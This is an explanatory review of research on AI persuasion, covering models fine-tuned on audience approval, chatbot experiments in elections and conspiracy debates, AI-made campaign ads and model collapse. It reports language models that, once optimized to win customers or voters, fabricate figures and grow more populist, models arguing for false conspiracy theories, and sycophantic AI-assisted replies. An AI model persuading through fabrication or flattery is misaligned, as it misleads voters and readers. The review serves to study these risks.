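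Training also made campaign speeches more divisive. The share of Qwen's speeches with populist language rose from 26.7% to 30.0% after rejection fine-tuning. One speech from before training called the candidate a defender of the Constitution without saying who was threatening it, while the speech for the same candidate after training blamed "the radical progressive left."

The original audience was odd and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Populist language rose in every run, by 19.3% on average, and misleading sales claims rose by 18.0%. But unsupported numbers in speeches did not increase on average, and the effect on social media posts ranged from a 25% decrease to a 77% increase.

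The automated checker adds uncertainty. It agreed with human judgment on 18 of 20 examples for four of the five faults El and Zou measured, and on 16 of 20 for the fifth. That is a small test for faults that occur in about 2% of messages. If the checker wrongly flagged one clean message in a hundred, about half of the messages it flagged would be false alarms. The change in rates is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same errors probably affect the measurements before and after training.

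El and Zou also tested some of the sales pitches on people. In 925 choices by 38 participants, the trained Llama's version won 56.2% of the time, almost the same as its rate with simulated shoppers. This supports the use of simulated shoppers, but they did not repeat the test for speeches or posts. They also acknowledge that real users might recognize and punish fabrications, which would reduce the incentive to make things up.

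The paper's title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off. If only one seller trains its model this way, it wins customers from the others. Once all sellers do, they split the customers evenly again, but their pitches remain more misleading, and a seller who returns to the honest version loses sales. Developers can block some of this training. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

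### Rewards that ignore how a model persuades

*Moloch's Bargain* used only simple training methods. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines reinforcement learning and finds that misbehavior increases substantially when the reward depends only on how far the reader's belief moves, regardless of whether the tactics are honest. Some of the resulting fabrications were deceptive, while others were hallucinations, false statements that a model produces by mistake. The researchers reduced the problem by combining guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also took the model's conduct into account. This combination made even smaller models better behaved and more persuasive.

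Persuasion and accuracy can also improve together. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) developed strategies for debates about questions with correct answers. On new questions, strategies selected for persuasiveness often matched or beat those selected for truth. These results may differ from El and Zou's because a debater has an opponent who can attack a false claim, whereas the simulated shoppers saw two pitches and no rebuttal.

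### Why the most persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Experiments with people suggest a second way that falsehood can increase. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a given position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, they moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

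A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions. They also fact-checked 466,769 claims using an automated method that they validated against professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
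|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Picking the reply that a reward model expected to persuade most (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |

The method in the second row resembles El and Zou's, but was used with real people. A reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and the chatbot then used the reply with the highest prediction out of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o's. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a commercial model or its safeguards.

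Other changes that people often worry about had smaller effects. Tailoring arguments to a participant's background and views added 0.43 points. Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information. Models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given a basic instruction to persuade. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

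But the extra claims were less reliable. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a short conversation probably runs out of well-established ones and continues with statements that only sound right.

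The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers had a large Llama model use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims were not associated with greater persuasiveness after controlling for the total number of claims. The number of false claims can therefore rise even if the audience has no preference for them, because the audience rewards more claims and the error rate rises with the number of claims. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, a chatbot made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about 0.9) were inaccurate.

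The same mechanism may explain part of El and Zou's social media result. In the Quetta example, the untrained model gave no casualty figures, one trained version gave the correct ones, and the other changed 78 to 80. A model that learns to include more figures has more chances to get one wrong. This could also explain why Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers nearly tripled, since one round of choosing between two drafts can at most double how often a fault appears, which is too little to account for the increase.

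Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in text conversations about UK policy, then slowed the AI down to test the importance of volume. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

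The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI started almost immediately and wrote 294 words. The AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practiced against it and studied its methods. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, the lead disappeared. This is strong evidence that much of the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, so it would have less of an advantage in a text message or a short social media reply.

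### Voters in three elections

People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about a single policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The US experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and randomly assigned each one a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

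Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points toward Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was substantially larger than that of traditional campaign ads, though not huge.

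The experiment also changed whom people said they would vote for if the election were held that day. The next table compares people who talked with a candidate's chatbot to those who talked with the rival's. The figures for Pierre Poilievre and the Polish candidates are for the standard version of the chatbot.

| Election | Participants | Increase in stated votes for the candidate (percentage points) |
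|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | about 1,500 | Mark Carney 8.4, Pierre Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | about 2,100 | Rafał Trzaskowski 9.5, Karol Nawrocki 6.3 |

Facts again made a difference to stated votes for Poilievre. After people talked with the standard pro-Poilievre chatbot, the share who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points. When the chatbot avoided facts and evidence, the share rose by only 2.5 points. The difference was not significant for Carney or either Polish candidate.

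The US chatbots won over some opponents of the candidate they promoted, and also made that candidate's existing supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote. Such a chatbot could bring voters closer together or drive them apart, depending on which voters it reaches. If each party's chatbot talked mostly to the party's own supporters, it would mainly strengthen existing preferences.

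Accuracy was a problem here too, even though the models were told to stick to facts. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that even with such instructions, AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know" and spread "uneven inaccuracies". A campaign could spread false claims without intending to, and one candidate's chatbot could spread more of them than another's.

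### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Falsehood was a side effect in those experiments, but *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it is the aim. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model assigned to argue either for or against it.

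| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | When arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

In the first two experiments, the average effects of arguing for and against a false theory did not differ significantly, but arguing against it produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

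In the first two experiments, participants rated the misleading chatbot as more informative and less adversarial than the debunking one, and thought its arguments were stronger. One reason may be that it supported an idea they already found partly credible. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while political identification made no reliable difference.

Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. When arguing for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect of the models tested, and 40.7% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller effect, though 88.6% of its claims were false. Grok was in between on both measures. These results fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the quantity of claims matters more than whether they are false, but three models are too few to establish it.

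The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by more than half and left debunking about as effective as before. It worked partly because GPT-4o declined to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, often arguing against it instead as it set out the facts. In these conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, only 64% of its earlier effect. By this calculation, weaker arguments account for somewhat more of the reduction than refusals do.

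The remaining effect is harder to prevent. With the instruction in place, only 5.9% of the chatbot's claims supporting a theory were clearly false, but it could still choose suggestive facts and leave out their context. Fact-checkers who examine one sentence at a time would find little to correct.

GPT-5.2 provided stronger protection without any added instruction to be accurate. It made a real attempt to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Among participants assigned to hear arguments for the theory, belief in it fell by an average of 14.0 points. The other three companies' models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, so this protection depends on a developer's choices and does not come automatically with greater ability.

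Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, people learned in a second conversation that the chatbot had misled them and why its false claims were wrong. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. Someone misled by a real campaign would rarely get such a correction, and might instead see a general one weeks later.

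People were also more cautious about what they would share than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations promoting the theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant. A change in belief may therefore spread less than its size suggests, although the experiment measured only what people said they would publish.

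### Would the effects survive in a real campaign?

People in these studies had agreed to talk with a chatbot about a chosen subject, and the voters in the *Nature* study knew that it would try to persuade them. A real campaign has to get people's attention first. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a more natural situation. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

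The secret persuasion had little effect. The researchers point out that everyday use may offer few opportunities to persuade. Arguments may still work when people do discuss politics, and a company willing to slant its chatbot could cover many issues or steer conversations toward them. But the study is better evidence about a slanted everyday assistant than a survey experiment in which everyone discusses politics.

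Even a persuasive chatbot can have little effect on an election if few voters talk to it. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 2% of them have a real conversation with its chatbot, and each conversation raises the chance of a vote for the candidate by 3 percentage points. The campaign gains 60 votes. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so if the texts went out a month before the election, the gain might be about 24 votes.

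*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It nonetheless concludes that AI persuasion was probably not yet a substantial threat to democracies, because campaigns could not easily get many voters to talk with chatbots. It predicts that the risk will grow as more people use them.

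A real opponent would also respond, for instance by calling the chatbot biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this in three-round conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. The chatbot persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. Such accusations could weaken a party's openly partisan chatbot more than one that appears neutral, which gives campaigns a reason to hide that a chatbot is theirs.

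*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The finding on tailoring matches the much larger UK experiments, but the one on interaction does not. A campaign that can't get voters into a long conversation might therefore lose little by sending everyone the same good message.

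However, the effects extend beyond survey answers. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with human experts, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A one-time donation is easier to influence than a vote weeks later, but it costs the participant money.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that campaigns for the US midterm elections were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call the technology revolutionary, while others say political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. It also reports that the bots record what voters want and that campaigns use this information to shape later messages.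 Even if a bot changes few votes, a campaign could therefore use it to learn which messages get a response. If the campaign keeps only those messages, it applies the kind of selection that made El and Zou's speeches more populist.

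## AI-written posts, articles and videos in public debate

A campaign chatbot depends on voters replying, while a post, article or video only has to be seen. AI has made all three very cheap to produce. Suppose a person paid $20 an hour writes ten comments an hour, so each comment costs $2. If a model writes a similar comment for half a cent, $2,000 buys 400,000 comments instead of 1,000.

A propagandist can use the savings to publish more, to write a different version for each audience, or to run accounts that pose as many separate people. Tailoring added little persuasion in the large UK experiments described earlier. Invented people may matter more, because readers judge a claim partly by who makes it and how many others seem to agree. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write news stories under the names of seven invented reporters.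 *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives tried to place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and that some legitimate outlets published them. The total was small, but each published story reached the outlet's existing readers under the outlet's name.

### How much is AI-made, and how much of it people see

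Researchers usually estimate the amount of AI-written text with detectors, programs that use style to predict whether a machine wrote a text. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By November 2024, it classified about half of new articles as AI-written, and the share then leveled off. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain most of that share.

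Search reduces readers' exposure to AI-written articles. Graphite found that AI had written 14% of the articles in Google's search results, compared with about 50% of new articles on the web. Established newspapers also publish less AI text than the web as a whole. Russell and colleagues (2025) checked 186,000 newspaper articles with a different detector and judged about 9% to be at least partly AI-written (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*).

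Video is harder to sample. Kapwing, a video-editing company, opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos shown to the account (21%) were AI-made. Because this figure comes from one account with no viewing history, it may not hold for other users or platforms.

All of these estimates predate the current generation of models, so the shares may now be higher. They also cover every subject, and an AI-written article about air fryers is neither political nor necessarily false. (Such text can still end up as training data, which the next section covers.)

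### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

People also use chatbots to draft their own comments. Wang and colleagues looked for the effects in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They collected about 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors from September 2021 through February 2022 and from the same months a year later. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, in the middle of the second period. The researchers measured how much comments changed after that date, then subtracted the change after the same date a year earlier, which should remove seasonal patterns.

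They scored each comment's political slant by its vocabulary. Phrases that Democrats used more often in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence," moved the score toward −1, while phrases that Republicans used more often, such as "illegal immigrants," moved it toward +1. Commenters counted as liberal-leaning if their comments from June through November 2021 averaged below zero, and as conservative-leaning if they averaged above zero.

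The researchers had no record of who used AI, so they inferred it from four signs: longer comments, more passive verbs, wording that was easy to predict with the older model GPT-2, and a low score from an OpenAI detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote the text. For some analyses, they labeled the 30% of comments with the lowest detector scores as AI-assisted.

After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 to the left relative to the previous year, and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 to the right. Wang and colleagues equate this with moving the median author on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. The shift was nearly four times as large among the 90% of authors who commented least, whose writing also showed more signs of AI use. Comments also became slightly less hostile and less toxic. The fall in toxicity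 was enough to move a comment from the middle of its side's toxicity ranking to the least toxic 20%.

Replies labeled AI-assisted also tended to move away from their author's usual slant and toward that of the post they answered. This reinforced the shared position when both people were on the same side and narrowed the difference when they were on opposite sides. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to sycophancy and conclude that the reinforcing effect outweighed the moderating effect.

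The comparisons with the most extreme 30% and the least toxic 20% make small changes sound large. A shift of 0.003 is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But at least half of all comments have a slant score of exactly zero, typically because they contain none of the partisan phrases, so even a shift this small moves a comment far up the ranking.

### Did ChatGPT cause the change?

The paper's regression results give the change in slant for each year separately. Negative numbers mean a move to the left:

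| Authors | After November 30, 2021 | After November 30, 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither group moved much after ChatGPT came out. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous year, when both groups drifted toward the center. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from this earlier pattern but did not find that the groups moved further apart in absolute terms.

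Regression to the mean probably explains the earlier drift. Someone who happened to write "gun violence" a few times in the fall of 2021 would count as liberal-leaning even if they rarely used partisan phrases. Over the following months, their score would fall back toward zero without any change in their views. Wang and colleagues classified authors using months that include September through November 2021, which is also the "before" period of the comparison year, so the chance wording that put people in a group also inflated their "before" scores. By the fall of 2022, this effect had mostly worn off. Subtracting the first year's drift from the second year's near-zero change would make the forum appear to polarize even if ChatGPT had no effect.

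The drift was largest among authors whose scores depend most on chance, as this explanation predicts. Less active authors have fewer comments to average, so a few phrases can decide their classification. Less active liberals moved 0.0084 toward the center in the first year and only 0.0002 in the second. The most extreme third of liberal authors, by starting score, moved 0.0150 toward the center in the first year and 0.0004 in the second.

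The evidence of AI use has a similar problem. Comments by less active authors scored as slightly more human after ChatGPT's release than before it. They look more machine-written in the analysis only because their scores had risen more the year before.

Wang and colleagues tested their method with false release dates for ChatGPT, which should give effects near zero if the method is sound. A date one year early gave effects of 0.0033 for liberals and 0.0030 for conservatives, as large as those for the real date but toward the center. A date six months early gave 0.0036 and 0.0020, also toward the center. They take this as evidence that no polarizing trend was already under way, but it also means that the method can produce effects of this size without ChatGPT. Using the date of the 2022 midterm elections, three weeks before the release, gave much smaller changes, which is evidence against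 the election as the cause of the shift in slant.

Both main measurements are also weak. Of seven other automated measures of political leaning, the closest explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the slant score. The score also attributed 61% of partisans' comments to conservative-leaning authors, although the forum is known for its liberal majority. One reason may be that a liberal who attacks "voter ID laws" gets a conservative score for using the phrase. The detector gave the median comment only a 17% chance of having a human author, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT's release.

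The fall in hostility is more credible. It happened in the second year itself, and the researchers had not sorted authors by hostility, so regression to the mean is a less likely explanation. But it was only about 0.03 standard deviations, and its cause is unclear. Only the "before" months included a midterm campaign, and Wang and colleagues report tests of the election date only for slant. Hostility also fell in comments labeled human-written, and fell most among the active authors, who showed few signs of AI use. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, but the end of an election campaign would explain the same facts more simply.

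The finding that replies echo posts doesn't depend on comparing two years. But the echoing may reflect shared vocabulary rather than agreement, because a reply that repeats a post's phrases gets a similar slant score even if it rejects the post's argument. Researchers could apply the same labels to replies from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the "AI-assisted" replies echoed posts just as much then, the detector would be picking out a writing style rather than AI use. Researchers could also classify authors by comments from before September 2021, which would remove the overlap behind the apparent shift in slant. Until someone runs these checks, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT polarized the forum.

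### How AI help changes the impression a writer makes

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on three political proposals. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's full paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their view. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

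| Readers' impression | Effect of AI help (points, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

The same people seemed more extreme but less angry when they used AI. Wang and colleagues reported this combination on Reddit too, but here the comparison is sound because each writer's opinion was the same in both versions.

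AI help also made writers seem more alike. Apparent confidence rose by about 18 points for the writers who sounded least confident, but by fewer than 3 for those who sounded most confident. Readers therefore lose a useful clue about who is unsure of what they are saying.

Letting people edit the text did little to prevent this. They changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Yet they rated the acceptability of AI making their political views seem more extreme at an average of only 35 out of 100. Warning writers about such effects did not change how often they edited the text or which version they chose.

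AI help changed readers' impressions less when the person wrote more first. Across 20 rating scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a number to work from and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. Polishing a draft with a chatbot therefore misrepresents the writer less than asking for a post from scratch.

Röttger and colleagues also tried to stop the models from making opinions seem more extreme. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect. Reward models trained on the readers' ratings did, but writers were then less willing to accept the text. In further tests with 8,798 readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more and found the AI text more persuasive when it distorted more. Fixing the problem might therefore make a company's writing tool less popular.

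The participants wrote on assigned topics, and their paragraphs were much longer than the Reddit comments, which averaged 34 words. The size of the effect on a typical social media reply is therefore uncertain.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

AI-made political advertising grew quickly during the 2026 US midterm campaign. In May, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, a report by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, counted 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, 20 of which had first run since the beginning of April. By September 4, the project had counted at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited the $187 million figure from Poynter, a journalism organization. That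 was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

The $187 million was the cost of showing the ads. AI makes an ad cheaper to produce, but a campaign still has to buy television time or online placement. As of the September count, spending averaged nearly $500,000 per ad.

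Not all of these ads were deceptive, because the Wesleyan count includes any ad with AI visuals, not only deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. But viewers often had no way to tell that an ad used AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found disclaimers on 48% of its 33 ads, but it searched for ads partly by looking for disclaimers, so it was more likely to find labeled ones. Federal law does not require such labels, and state laws vary. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame these uneven rules for the missing disclosures. Unlabeled ads are also harder to identify, so the project regards its totals as undercounts.

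Election results are weak evidence of whether AI-generated political ads worked. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily, but without the ads they might have lost by more or by less. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to run an ad in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those elsewhere. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still consider AI's effectiveness an open question.

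Deepfakes caused less visible damage than many people had feared. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) quotes a field report in which Harvard's Ash Center said that, as of late October, it knew of no standout case of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters. A large, public deception before then is therefore unlikely. But a fake recording shared in private groups would be easier to miss, and the report came out before the last days of the campaign, when there is little time to correct a false story.

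Safeguards in AI products don't explain the absence of a major case. Ahmed describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026 and again in October. Chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but they could still produce fake election images. Most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it.

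### Does the supply of misinformation matter?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because the supply of false claims already far exceeds what people want to read. Most people see little misinformation, and a small, highly partisan minority consumes much of it. These people seek it out because they distrust institutions or want support for their side. They can already find as much as they like, so producing more false articles would not make them read more.

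They make similar arguments about the quality of fakes and the tailoring of messages to individuals. Propagandists could fake photographs long before generative AI, and they often need only a real picture and a false caption. A message tailored to one person still has to reach that person and change their mind, and both are difficult.

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this view. AI-written articles made up a much smaller share of search results than of the web, and campaigns had to pay heavily to put AI-made ads in front of voters. But the argument assumes that false content competes with plenty of other material. One AI-built site, the Ballot Brief, became a common source for chatbots' election answers because it filled a data void, where little other material existed. The people who read those answers had not gone looking for partisan material.

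Coordinated AI personas are a harder case for the argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns of groups of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to catch because they often posted the same text many times, whereas a language model can give every account its own history and way of writing.

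Such accounts can reach people who don't want misinformation by joining discussions they already follow, perhaps about schools or a football team, and bringing up politics after other members have come to trust them. They can also change what appears to be the majority view. If 10 of 40 people in a discussion support a proposal, adding 30 invented supporters raises apparent support from 25% to 57% (40 of 70), and none of them has to make a false claim about the proposal. People who take their cues from the group may then change their position or keep quiet.

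A swarm still needs people to see its posts. New accounts have few followers, platforms remove some of them, and a ranking algorithm may show their posts to almost nobody. The accounts could reply to and repost one another, which an algorithm might count as real interest, but this would also create a pattern that platforms can look for. Schroeder and colleagues describe the threat but do not measure its effect on an actual election. To measure that effect, researchers would need the platforms' data on who saw the posts, and surveys to find out whether those people later misjudged what others believed.

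## AI systems that learn from AI output and from one another

Developers train new models on web pages that include AI-written text. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, also read one another's output. Some people pick up habits from models and then write text that later models learn from. In each of these loops, an error can grow with every pass or disappear.

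### People who learn from a model trained on people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced how a small human error passed into a model and back into people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. In each of 300 rounds, 50 other people did the same task, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change their own.

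| Stage | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Classifier trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the classifier | 49.9% |
| New group, average while working with it | 56.3% |
| New group, last of six blocks | 61.4% |

The classifier leaned toward "sad" about five times as strongly as the people it had learned from (15.3 percentage points above 50%, compared with 3.1). The last two rows include only answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer in that round, so people had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

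The error did not grow when people replaced the classifier. A second group studied the first group's answers and then said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the first group's rate. A third group worked with the second group's answers, and its rate hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

Part of the classifier's influence came from people's belief that it was an AI. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the classifier, but in only 17% when the researchers told them it was another person. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, the share of "more sad" answers people gave rose from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last. Trust in AI can therefore strengthen an error even when the answers people see come from other humans.

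The classifier itself amplifies the lean in its training answers because always giving the more common answer can make it right more often. Suppose the faces gave it no useful information and 53% of the training answers were "sad." A program that said "sad" at random 53% of the time would match those answers in 50.2% of cases (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47), while one that always said "sad" would match them in 53%. If a system has to return one answer and training rewards it for being right as often as possible, it does best by always returning the more common label, which turns a 53% lean into 100%.

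Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the classifier on random labels, 53% of them "sad," and it classified every set as sad. When they instead took correct labels and switched enough of them to create the same 3-point lean, the classifier reproduced that lean without increasing it. Training on the participants' real answers, which were right 63% of the time, produced a lean in between. The amplification therefore depends on how inconsistent the human judgments are. Political judgments are often inconsistent, so a system that always returns the majority view can greatly amplify a lean in them. Heavy training on human ratings pushes a language model toward similar behavior.

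The loop can also improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots were heading right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their own estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. The researchers had programmed the bias into the algorithm, so people can pick up an error from a machine even when it didn't start as a human error.

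A test with a commercial-style image generator examined something closer to social prejudice. Asked for photographs of a financial manager, Stable Diffusion produced images of white men 85% of the time. When participants were asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose the white man in 32.4% of trials before seeing these images and 38.2% afterward. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

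These experiments cover only one cycle, because nobody trained a second classifier on responses from the people whom the first had biased. Glickman and Sharot also did not measure how long the effects last. People have some resistance to bias. The first group answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in its first block but 51.9% in later ones, so practice alone removed most of its bias toward that answer.

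### Model collapse

The second loop does not involve people. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned of "model collapse," in which each generation of models trains on text from the previous one and gradually represents the original data less accurately. Rare content disappears first, and later the output narrows until it barely resembles the original.

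This can happen even if every model copies its training text perfectly, because a finite sample can miss rare things. If a share q of documents expresses some view, the chance that a sample of M documents contains none of them is

chance of losing the view = (1 − q)^M

If one document in a thousand expresses a view, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the view cannot learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. If each model keeps training only on the previous model's output, eventually only one kind of document remains, and the chance that it is a given kind equals that kind's original share. If 60% of the original text came from one political camp and 40% from another, only the larger camp's text would remain in 60% of such chains, and only the smaller camp's in the other 40%. This process, called model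 collapse, would thus eliminate one side's text by chance rather than make the two sides more hostile.

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement for the whole collection. They trained the next model on that replacement and repeated the process. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

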